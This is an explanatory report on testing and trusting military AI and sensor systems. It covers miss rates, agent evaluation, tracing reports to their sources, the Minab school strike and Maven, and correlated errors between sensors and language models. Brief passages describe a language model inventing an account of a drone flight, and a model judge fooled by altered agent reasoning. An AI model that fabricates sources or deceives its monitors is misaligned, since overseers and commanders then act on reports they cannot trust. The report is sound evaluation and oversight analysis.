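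Some misses come to light by accident. In October 2026, a school district in Michigan said its detection system had not gone off when a student brought in a loaded gun (Escalante and White, 2026, *Kalamazoo Public Schools*). One known miss proves that the miss rate isn't zero, but the rate can't be calculated from it because nobody knows how many other guns passed the scanner or how many weapons it would have caught.

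#### The gun that Omnilert's cameras missed

Omnilert's software instead looks for visible guns in images from a school's existing cameras. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing a 16-year-old student and then himself. The software was running but did not detect his pistol. Omnilert later confirmed to Undark that he had not shown the weapon within view of any camera running gun detection, although the location had cameras.

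This was a coverage failure. The company blames the school district's choice of which cameras to equip. WPLN, a Nashville radio station, reports the company's argument that the system was "fully functional" because the same camera alerted when police officers drew their guns after the first shots. That alert is good evidence that the software could recognise a gun in front of that camera, but the students needed assurance that it would detect a gun wherever someone drew one. A demonstration in front of an equipped camera would have hidden the gap, while a tester walking through the cafeteria with a dummy pistol could have exposed it before the shooting.

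The district has since added the software to more cameras and installed another detection system. A student injured in the shooting sued Omnilert and a second company, System Integrations, in May 2026. According to NewsChannel 5, the complaint alleges that the detection system was installed and operational during the shooting. Omnilert now recommends enabling detection on all eligible cameras where feasible.

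More cameras also mean more opportunities for false alarms, which can be dangerous when the response is armed. In October 2025 Omnilert's software flagged a bag of chips as a gun outside a school in Baltimore County. The Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert* describes a lawsuit filed on 17 November 2026 for four teenagers whom police allegedly handcuffed and searched at gunpoint. According to the complaint, officials had already cancelled the alert, but this didn't stop the police response. If that is right, a test that counted only the software's mistakes would have missed this second failure. Testers should follow some planted false alarms through to the people who respond.

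### Why test results carry over poorly to agents

Unlike a scanner, which gives one answer about one person, an AI agent reports at the end of many steps. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether established military tests still work for such systems. The researchers extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind those practices. They concluded that agents weaken all eight.

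The seeded test relies on several of these assumptions. Testers assume they can specify the system's inputs in advance, but an agent chooses its own sources. If they plant a dummy launcher in one sector and the agent never queries the drone covering that sector, they learn how the agent chooses sources but not whether it can recognise launchers. Testers also assume that the connected tools stay fixed, but an agent may gain new tools or helper agents after certification.

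The 3 ÷ n bound depends on the trials being independent draws from a stable process. Each step an agent takes becomes input for the next, so a small early difference can send two runs from the same starting point in different directions. For example, if errors were independent, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would complete 30 steps without an error in about 74 per cent of runs. Errors probably aren't independent, because one wrong inference can cause several more, or a later step can correct it. Testers therefore have to measure whole runs, and they can't treat runs that share a memory as independent trials.

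An agent's memory causes a further problem, because testers normally assume that their results remain valid until someone changes the system. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains a map of ships for a naval task group. When the watch changes, the new officer inherits both the agent's observations and its inferences from them, and cannot tell which is which. After some weeks the agent may behave differently from when it was tested, but testers who follow the usual rule of retesting after every change would not retest it, because nobody has installed an update.

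Another assumption is that testers can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample from each. In a second scenario, an agent recommends moving a maintenance unit between support areas and moving the unit that screens the main force, an hour before the attack. Both moves reassign a unit, but the second leaves the main force exposed, and testers learn nothing about it by testing the first. The remaining assumptions are that the system's objective stays fixed, that results for individual components hold once they work together, and that a human can supervise the whole system.

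A drone camera misses when it fails to detect a launcher that was there. A miss is also harder to define for an agent that reduces a thousand reports to three options, because somebody has to decide which omitted facts mattered. Testers can plant a report of an ambush on the recommended route and check whether it reaches the commander, but this tests only some of the possible omissions. Language models can grade the rest at scale, though an enemy may be able to fool them. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised a model judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They recommend using such judges for exploration and triage rather than certification.

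They don't conclude that testing agents is hopeless. They think the evidence can't support a broad claim such as "the system behaves safely", but that narrower claims are possible if the methods mature:

- The agent is reliable in a defined role and context, such as proposing supply routes in one region.
- Testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks acceptable.
- Separate software checks high-consequence actions against fixed rules and blocks violations before they take effect.
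- Testers have measured how much the results vary between runs.

The third is perhaps the most useful for reassurance. A rule could stop an agent from reporting an area clear unless its log contains an image of that area from the past hour. This would prevent the agent from relying on an old survey, though it wouldn't make the image analysis more accurate. Richard and colleagues also want evidence to have an expiry date and a named owner, and they want monitoring and new baselines after the system enters service.

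The paper infers the problems from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods, and includes no trials of its own. It covers only public documents, so classified programmes may already have better methods. Even so, the argument about independent trials is hard to refute, and it applies directly to the Pentagon's Agent Network.

### Who tests military systems

Each US armed service has an operational test agency, separate from the offices that develop and buy equipment, that tests systems with ordinary troops in realistic conditions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office Congress created in 1983, oversees these tests and reports on them directly to the defence secretary and Congress. Federal law requires major weapons programmes to complete operational testing before full-rate production. This requirement may not cover a software tool bought outside such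 a programme, although the director can choose to oversee other systems.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the director's office from about 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The service agencies still run the trials, so independent testing continues. But fewer people now check the test plans and conclusions, while the department is buying systems that are harder to test.

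The Pentagon's rules for testing AI are spread across several documents. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) lists those that applied to software purchases in November 2025, including the general testing instruction, DoDI 5000.89 (2020), and separate guidance on testing AI from the Pentagon's AI office (2024). The department also published a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoDM 5000.101, in December 2024. When Lugo and Davis traced an imaginary AI program through the process for buying software, they found weak or missing direction on when to retrain a model and how to manage declining performance. Program offices have to interpret these points for themselves. Retraining a model makes earlier seeded test results out of date, so an office with no rule for retraining probably has no fixed trigger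 for a new test either.

The Ministry of Defence set out British policy in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, issued in November 2024. It covers the whole life of an AI system, including testing before use and monitoring afterwards. The ministry's laboratory, Dstl, evaluates new technology, and the company QinetiQ runs many of the test ranges under a long-term contract. QinetiQ also sells defence technology, so a buyer who wants an independent result should ask who designed the trial, who planted the targets and who could edit the report.

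## Tracing a report to the observation behind it

A seeded test shows how a system performs over hundreds of reports, but the convoy commander has a single report about a bridge. Even a system with an excellent test record could have based that report on a three-week-old survey. To check whether it did, the commander has to trace the report to the observation behind it, if there was one.

### Six questions to ask about a clear report

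The questions start with the observation because the other answers hardly matter if nobody observed the bridge. This table gives invented answers for a commander who asks at 06:26.

| Question | Acceptable answer | Unacceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| What was observed? | The road and both verges for 200 metres either side of the bridge, except 15 metres under trees | The bridge area |
| By which sensor? | A drone's daylight and infrared cameras, which can't see below the road surface | Multiple sources |
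| When? | 06:10 to 06:14 today | Map updated 06:25 |
| What was inferred from it? | The pictures show no people or vehicles. "Safe to cross" is an inference from that and from a month without attacks here | Safe to cross, 97 per cent |
| Which records were consulted? | The engineers' mine survey, last checked on the ground three weeks ago. The police incident log was unavailable | All relevant databases |
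| What would have triggered a warning? | A person, a vehicle or freshly dug earth, or a video link down for five seconds. A mine under old tarmac would not | The system alerts users to threats |

The unacceptable answers sound reassuring, and some may be true, but the commander could get any of them even if the video link had dropped.

A bad answer leaves the commander with the risk from before the report, but doesn't show that the report is false. In the 2,000-site example, that risk is 5 per cent instead of 0.55 per cent. A commander with a safe detour might then take it, while one under fire on the open road might reasonably cross anyway.

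Operators need to know when the sensor recorded the picture. A screen may only show when the software last refreshed the map, which can be a minute ago even if the picture is a month old. Suppose the enemy mines 18 harmless sites a week, all of them among the 1,815 that the system has reported clear. After three weeks, 64 of those reports are false instead of 10, even though the software has made no new mistakes, and the risk that any given site is mined has risen to 3.5 per cent.

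A recently edited record may also be based on an old observation. Someone may have corrected the spelling of a street name yesterday in the entry for a building that nobody has looked at for ten years. The operator needs to know when someone last checked the entry against the real place, but many databases don't store that date separately from the date of the last edit.

Operators should use flight logs, image files and database histories to trace a report to its source. A language model can write a convincing account of a drone flight that never took place, so its description of its sources needs a link to the original image.

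People tend to skip the question about warnings, because a quiet system doesn't seem to need checking. On 1 March 2026, the second day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait had been sheltering in bunkers since 7am. At about 9.38 the port's loudspeaker announced an "all clear", and they took off their helmets and went back to work. Some 20 minutes later an Iranian drone hit their command post and killed six of them. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press story about the Army's review, reports that radar had not detected the drone and that no alarm sounded before it hit. Nothing in that account suggests that AI was involved. But an alarm that depends on detection can't sound for a drone that no sensor picks up, so the silence after 9.38 was no evidence that such a drone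 wasn't coming.

### Command and state at Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened, as designed, to release pressure from the reactor's cooling system. It should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and coolant escaped through it. The control system had sent the signal to close and a light on the control panel had gone out, so the operators concluded that the valve was shut.

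The light tracked the electrical signal that operated the valve, so it accurately showed that the control system had signalled the valve to close, but nothing measured whether it had closed. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, as it would be if steam were passing through, but the valve had leaked before the accident and the operators attributed the heat to that leak. Another gauge made the cooling system look too full, so they cut back the emergency water. The leak went on for more than two hours, until a newly arrived supervisor had a second valve closed. By then the core was badly damaged, and about half of it melted during the accident. US regulators afterwards required plants to install a direct indication of whether such valves were open or closed.

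Engineers call this the difference between command (what somebody ordered) and state (what is the case). Military software can blur the two in the same way. "Sector 7 covered" may mean that the planning tool assigned a drone to sector 7, even if the drone turned back because of icing. "Warning sent" may mean that a message left the server, even if the company on the road had no reception. "Target reviewed" may mean that somebody clicked a button. In each case the operator should ask for evidence that the result itself would have produced, such as the drone's position log and pictures, or a reply from the company. A position sensor on a valve can stick too, but then it takes two faults to mislead the operator instead of one.

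### What the next watch inherits

An operations room runs around the clock, so each crew, or watch, briefs the next on the situation. Software increasingly writes the summary. At US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, one tool uses Maven data on aircraft and cargo to summarise the past 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026), which relays an interview with the command's AI chief, also reports that four or five people used to spend hours on this. The time saving is probably real, though nobody has independently verified it. However, the commander could have asked those people which parts of the summary they had seen in the data and which they had guessed.

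An inference can be mistaken for an observation as reports are passed on. Suppose a drone films two lorries stopping at a farm for 20 minutes at 02:00. The software infers that they unloaded supplies and marks the farm as a supply point. At 06:00 the watch changes, and the new officer sees a supply point on the map with no sign that it was inferred. At 09:00 another lorry stops there, and the software classifies it as military, partly because it is at a supply point. The afternoon summary then describes an "active supply point, confirmed over two watches", although the only observations are of three lorries stopping at a farm. The second inference appears to confirm the first but partly depends on it.

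The same thing can happen with a "clear" report, which in the 2,000-site example divides the odds of a threat by 9.5. Suppose the night watch marks a site "clear" on the map and the morning summary repeats it. An officer who takes these for two separate inspections will divide the odds by 9.5 twice and get a risk of about 0.06 per cent. There was only one inspection, so the risk is still 0.55 per cent, or higher if anyone could have laid a mine overnight.

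Richard and colleagues had this danger in mind when they imagined an agent that passes a shipping map from one naval watch to the next. Designers can reduce the danger by keeping the time and sensor attached to every item and displaying inferences differently from observations. The incoming officer could then hide everything except what a sensor recorded in the past six hours and see how much of the map is left.

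### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds in Minab, a city in southern Iran, while school was in session. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an NPR interview, gives a death toll of at least 156, of whom 120 were children and 26 were teachers. Other reports say 123 or more children died. The United States at first denied responsibility, but NPR confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the US responsible.

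Officials involved in the Pentagon's later, still unpublished probe gave the fullest account of the causes, speaking anonymously to Bloomberg. They describe an accumulation of small errors rather than one catastrophic decision. The Los Angeles Times carries Bloomberg's investigation under the title *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Commercial satellite images suggest that by 2017 walls and new entrances separated the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. The school operated openly, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that it had had an online presence for years.

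One US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and logged remarks about them in 2019, but in a system with no connection to the military's primary intelligence database, which targeting relies on. That database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises earlier reporting on why such an error could happen. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to the authoritative target list. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years without correcting the entry.

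According to The New York Times, as relayed by The Decoder and The Free Press Journal, targeting staff also used satellite images that were about seven years old. The Free Press Journal adds that the school didn't appear in them. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, because commercial images already showed the playground in early 2019, seven years before the strike. Either the images were older than reported, or they showed the changes and nobody recognised a school. Newer images would have solved the first problem. Solving the second would also have required someone, or some software, to compare them with older ones.

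In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists, including assessing how each target serves the operation, used to take hours. The officials say Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Just Security writes that officers at Central Command reportedly produced the strike coordinates from the outdated data without checking it against current imagery.

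The questions about the bridge would have exposed the weakness here. "Revolutionary Guard facility" was an inference from an observation that predated the school. An officer who asked when anyone had last observed the building would have received a date many years back or no date. The question about records would have been less useful, because the answer, "the primary intelligence database", would have sounded reliable. Only someone who knew about the unconnected system would have asked for the 2019 note.

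### Silence that staff took for a check

Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale information or contradictions in the intelligence behind a target, according to the officials. It isn't clear why they expected this. No one has reported that Maven raised a flag over Minab. Staff who expected flags took the absence of one to mean that the intelligence had passed a check, though Maven had never reported that it had.

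How much a missing warning should reassure staff depends on how likely the system was to give one if something was wrong. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 target files are badly out of date. A function that catches 90 per cent of them, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, would leave 933 files unflagged, 2 of them badly out of date. An unflagged file would then have about a 0.2 per cent chance of being badly out of date. If no such function exists, no files are flagged and the chance remains 2 per cent. Staff who believe the function exists, with nothing on the screen to correct them, are then relying on files about nine times as risky as they think.

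A second safeguard at Minab may have failed in a similar way. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes common practice for targets chosen in advance. Human reviewers check each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they send it for computer-vision analysis, which can compare satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. The tool best suited to detecting a new wall therefore runs only after a person has noticed something odd. It is not known whether anyone requested the comparison for Minab. If nobody did, the lack of a computer-vision warning was not evidence that the site was unchanged.

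An additional, optional step called target vetting checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that it remains unclear whether it also vetted them. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign, but that describes what ought to happen. The words "target reviewed" would look the same on a screen whether or not the vetting took place.

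### The dispute over blame

The probe's officials blame a combination of factors, including outdated intelligence, the rushed timetable and over-reliance on Maven. They are closest to the evidence, but they are anonymous and said they could share only part of what they knew. Outsiders also cannot compare their account with the report. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said in October 2026 that the report had been nearly complete for months. *Geneva's Empty KILLER ROBOT Mandate, Ongoing Wars, Palantir in the Spotlight* (2026), from the commentary newsletter Banner and Backbone, still described it as unreleased in late November.

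Palantir, which makes Maven, rejects the charge. A spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In October, Shyam Sankar, its chief technology officer, called the Bloomberg reporting "wrong" and the likely cause "human error", according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*, though he also said people should wait for the final investigation. More generally, he says in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) that a carmaker is responsible for a defective car and the driver is responsible for steering a working one into a neighbour's house.

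Palantir has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it is probably right about the data. Two people familiar with its contracts confirmed that the government has primary responsibility for what goes into Maven. They also said it isn't unusual for users of such tools to understand them differently from what the contract says. The car comparison is weak here, because a driver knows that the car won't steer itself round the neighbour's house, whereas some Maven users apparently thought the software was checking the intelligence. The maker shares the fault if the product or its training encouraged that belief, but if users came to it on their own, the fault lies mostly with their commanders. The public evidence doesn't show which of these happened.

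Former military officials told Albergotti in March that the people who gathered the intelligence and analysed the photographs were to blame for the error, not AI. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have prevented it. Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. His claim is technically plausible, because software is good at comparing two images of the same roof. But Maven already combined more than 150 data inputs, and the school still reached the target list. Software can't detect a change if nobody has set up the comparison, and it can't use evidence in a database it can't search.

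The wider record doesn't show that adding AI makes such errors rarer either. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis published by Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm, which increased. Other factors can increase harm during a campaign, so this doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase, and the software has changed a great deal since then. But the finding does count against assuming that AI would have saved the school.

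"Human error" and "over-reliance on AI" are compatible explanations. People failed to correct the entry, and other people then failed to catch the mistake, in some cases because they thought Maven would. The two camps disagree about whether the staff would have looked harder without Maven. They might not have. The Free Press Journal, retelling the Bloomberg investigation, reports that the databases, communications and computer logs investigators examined showed staff were highly confident that the site was a Revolutionary Guard facility. If that confidence came from the database entry, they might have skipped the check with any software or none. But the officials say Maven compressed the work into minutes, which left less time for doubts to arise.

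AI's exact role in the Minab strike may never be known. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls it unclear. In EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the retired general David Petraeus says he believes a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but a human can base a final decision on a report that nobody has traced. Iran's envoy told the UN Security Council on 24 November that the US had used Maven and Claude to identify and prioritise targets on 28 February, the day of the strike, and that private companies' involvement doesn't shield a state from accountability. According to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026), he cited published reports, so his statement adds a government's position but no new evidence. The military's own records may not help much. After strikes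 in Iraq in February 2024, a senior US official boasted that AI had helped to find the targets, yet Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran examined whether the United States met its legal duty to verify the target. It concluded that the US had not taken every feasible step to check whether the building was a military objective, a failure that "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report. The finding on verification doesn't depend on whether an analyst or an algorithm made the mistake, because the duty falls on the people who plan the attack. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, reached a similar view. He said there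 is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, and he described targeting as a career field that had withered over two decades of counterterrorism.

### Maven's re-review function

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it looks for facts that would disqualify the target and flags inconsistencies that "human review may have missed". This resembles the check that some staff had imagined. The same person said it has already caught some anomalies, which is encouraging, but nobody can calculate its miss rate without knowing how many bad files it has passed.

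Whether the new AI is an independent check depends on which sources it uses. Unlike the earlier steps, it has the useful task of looking for reasons against a strike. Sankar says it "double checks more of the work outside the process that we own", which suggests that it examines the government's intelligence as well as Palantir's own output. But if it consults only the primary database and the images already in the file, it will find that they agree. At Minab they may well have agreed because both were old. To catch that error, the AI would need a recent image, a public map or the system that held the 2019 note. Palantir has not said publicly whether the AI has access to any of these.

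Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets have become schools, clinics or homes, and that staff catch 6 of them. If the function Palantir added uses other evidence and catches half of the remaining 4, 2 get through. If it uses the same stale files as the staff, it will tend to miss the same 4. Staff who know about the function may also stop checking for themselves. If it then catches only half of the 10 bad targets, 5 get through, one more than the staff missed without it.

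False alarms also matter, because a function that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the 990 valid targets would give staff about 50 files to examine on top of the correctly flagged ones. That would be a small burden with weeks to spare, but in the last days of February 2026, staff might have dismissed the flags in bulk, or commanders might have held back strikes on missile launchers that were about to fire.

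An outside team could test much of this without waiting for another war. It could restore the Minab file as of 27 February and run the function on it. The developers presumably had Minab in mind, so a pass on that file alone would prove little. The team should add other sites that have changed use, including some where the only evidence is in an unconnected database. It should also disconnect the function during part of the test and see what appears on the screen. If a target looks the same whether the function found nothing or did not run, staff will again be unable to tell whether the target was checked.

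## Confirming a report with independent sensors

An all-clear report based on a four-minute-old picture can still be wrong, because the software may have misread the picture or the camera may have been unable to detect the threat. The convoy commander can guard against these errors with a second source, but only if that source is likely to be right when the first is wrong.

Two sources are independent if their errors have different causes, so that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. Sources with different makers, names or screens aren't necessarily independent. A daylight camera and an infrared camera on the same drone detect different wavelengths, so camouflage that hides a man from one may not hide him from the other. But neither can see a mine under the road, and both pictures disappear if the drone's data link drops. A dropped link is a common-cause failure, a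 single fault that makes several apparently separate sources fail together.

### Checking for shared causes

Sources can be independent with respect to one cause of error and not another, so the operator has to compare them cause by cause.

| Do the sources share... | Example of a fault that would mislead both |
|---|---|
| Physics? | Two cameras can't see a mine under tarmac |
| Location? | The same wall blocks the view of two sensors on one mast |
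| Power? | A generator fails and both sensors go dark |
| Data link? | Jamming freezes both pictures |
| Software? | A threshold set too high discards faint detections from both |
| Training data? | Two classifiers trained in the desert fail to recognise a launcher in snow |
| Database? | Two programs look up the same out-of-date entry |
| Staff? | The analyst who misread the first image also reads the second |

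Most pairs of sources share something. If two cameras have the same power supply, an operator can still check one against the other for misread images, provided both are running.

Two displays fed by one database are a single source. If the wall map at headquarters and the commander's tablet both take a bridge's status from the same entry, an error in that entry appears on both, so the commander cannot confirm the map by checking the tablet.

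### What a second sensor adds

Suppose a second sensor also misses 10 per cent of threats. If the two sensors miss threats independently, the chance that both miss the same one is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If their misses tend to coincide, the chance is higher. The correlation ρ (rho) measures this tendency. It is 0 for independent misses and 1 for sensors that miss exactly the same threats. For two sensors with the same miss rate p:

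Chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each sensor misses 10 per cent of threats (p) and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.3, 3.7 per cent of threats get past both. The second sensor misses 37 per cent of the threats the first one missed, compared with 10 per cent if their misses were independent.

A shared blind spot can make the correlation much higher. In the earlier case, where 30 of 100 threats are underground, one camera misses 37. Adding a second camera reduces the number missed only to about 31, even if the two cameras' errors above ground are independent, because neither can see the 30 underground. Over all 100 threats, the correlation between the two cameras' misses is 0.73.

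Testers can estimate the correlation by running both sensors against the same planted threats and counting how often both miss. With 300 planted threats, independent sensors would both miss about 3, while sensors with a correlation of 0.3 would both miss about 11. Testing each sensor on a different day would measure each sensor's miss rate but not the correlation.

### Confirming an alarm and confirming a clear report

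If either of two independent sensors can raise the alarm, the system misses only 1 per cent of threats, compared with 10 per cent for a single sensor. But the false-alarm rate rises from 5 to 9.75 per cent, because a harmless site stays unflagged only if both sensors pass it. If both sensors must flag a site, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.25 per cent, but misses rise to 19 per cent, because a miss by either sensor prevents the alarm.

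| Who can raise the alarm | Threats missed (of 100) | Harmless sites flagged (of 1,900) | Risk after a clear report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, working alone | 10 | 95 | 0.55% |
| Either of two independent sensors | 1 | 185 | 0.06% |
| Either of two sensors, correlation 0.3 | 4 | 158 | 0.21% |
| Only both of two independent sensors together | 19 | 5 | 0.99% |

A rule that requires both sensors to agree suits a commander about to fire on a site, because it nearly eliminates false alarms. It is the wrong rule for a convoy about to cross a bridge, because it makes the risk of missing a threat almost twice as high as with one sensor.

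A system that raises an alarm only when both sensors detect a threat reports a site clear when they disagree. In this example, they disagree at about 199 sites, 18 of which hold a threat. The risk at such a site is therefore 9 per cent, higher than the 5 per cent before anyone looked. Designers can avoid misleading the commander by displaying each sensor's result separately, which shows whether both found nothing or one flagged a threat.

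Letting either sensor raise the alarm also produces more false alarms. Search teams would visit 185 harmless sites instead of 95, and a convoy might stop in the open because of a false detection. If stopping is as dangerous as crossing, the commander might accept a higher miss rate in exchange for fewer false alarms.

### Separately written programs that fail together

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program independently. This method, called N-version programming, runs all the versions side by side and uses the majority answer. It was expensive, but *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) notes that language models have made programs cheaper to write and that people have started experimenting with the method again.

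The method depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two universities, in Virginia and California, to each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all of them on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

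Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such cases. Chance can't plausibly explain a tenfold excess in a test of this size. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

A second program can be of little use as a check on the first. In one pair, a program written in Virginia failed on 323 cases, and a program written in California failed on every one of them. The Californian program was right on 99.9 per cent of all cases, so it would have looked like an excellent backup. The two may have given different wrong answers in some of the 323 cases. Comparing them would then have revealed an error, but not the right answer.

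Knight and Leveson traced some of the joint failures to specific mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but fails in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. The programmers worked separately but went wrong in the same places because those parts of the problem were hard, not because of the specification.

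The experiment tested short programs that students wrote for one problem, though some of the students had worked as professionals. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts. Supporters of the method criticised them, and they replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticism misdescribed their work. A different application might produce fewer joint failures, but a supplier who multiplies two small failure rates together now has to justify treating the failures as independent.

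### Using one language model to check another

Operators might use one language model to check a summary that another wrote. The models may come from different companies, but those companies train on much of the same text and often use similar methods.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random choice. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. An operator who buys the two best models may therefore get two that tend to make the same errors.

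These percentages show how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They can't be used as the correlation ρ in the formula for two sensors, which depends on how often both are wrong about the same question. If the only possible answers are "clear" and "threat", two wrong models always agree, so testers need to count how often both are wrong about the same site.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. Graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the mistake as correct. They underrated more accurate models because they marked some correct answers as wrong. In an operations room, a weak checking model would approve some false all-clear reports and reject some true ones. The researchers recommend measuring the error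 rates of each pair of models against ground truth.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. This comparison is slightly unfair to voting, since a user without an answer key wouldn't know which model was best. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

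Showing a model another model's conclusion creates a further risk. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a model is more likely to adopt an outside source's wrong answer when it already leans towards that answer. If two sources are wrong equally often, the one whose errors resemble the model's own does more harm.

Both sets of results come from multiple-choice, exam-style questions, so the percentages don't carry over directly to drone video or intelligence files. They are still a reason to test whether models are independent instead of assuming it. A second model is probably more useful if it receives the original images and logs instead of the first model's summary, and answers before seeing the first model's answer. A check that doesn't use a language model, such as a program that compares the image's time stamp with the time of the report, is even better.

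### Outvoting faulty sources

If up to f sources may be faulty, a majority vote needs at least 2f + 1 sources to be sure of the right answer. Tolerating one faulty source therefore takes three sources in total, and tolerating two takes five. This assumes a trusted voter, meaning a device or person that receives every source's answer and counts the votes correctly.

Drones or command posts that share data without a central station have no trusted voter, so they must agree among themselves, and a faulty node may send different messages to different neighbours. In 1980 the computer scientists Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved that agreement despite f faulty nodes takes at least 3f + 1 nodes in total if the messages are unauthenticated, so that a node can alter another node's message when relaying it.

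Three nodes aren't enough to tolerate one fault. Suppose headquarters tells post A that the bridge is clear, but post B tells A that headquarters reported a threat. Either headquarters sent two different messages or B is misquoting it, and A can't tell which. With a third post, A can take the majority of its own message and two relayed ones. All the working posts then reach the same conclusion, which matches the message headquarters sent if headquarters is working. If every message carries a signature that other nodes can't forge, B can't misquote headquarters, and fewer nodes are enough.

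These formulas are based on the number of faulty sources, and one common-cause failure can produce several. If three of five programs read the same out-of-date database entry, that one clerical error gives the wrong answer a majority.

Voting works well when independent sensors all look for the same thing. In the 2,000-site example, three sensors under a two-out-of-three rule would miss about 3 threats and flag 14 harmless sites, fewer of each than a single sensor would. But if two cameras find nothing on the road and a ground-penetrating radar finds a mine, the cameras would outvote the radar, even though they could never have seen the mine. Before counting votes, the system should exclude any sensor that couldn't have detected the threat in question.

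### Satellites and radar in nuclear warning

The case for requiring two sensors to agree is strong in nuclear warning, where acting on a false alarm could start a war. The American system detects missiles in two physically different ways. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars track the missile itself, in some cases several minutes later. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, calls this "dual phenomenology" and describes it as a critical feature of the design.

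Different kinds of sensors make different mistakes. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how the Pentagon woke Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, who wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes". An infrared satellite would not have detected a launch, because the spent rocket's motor was not burning.

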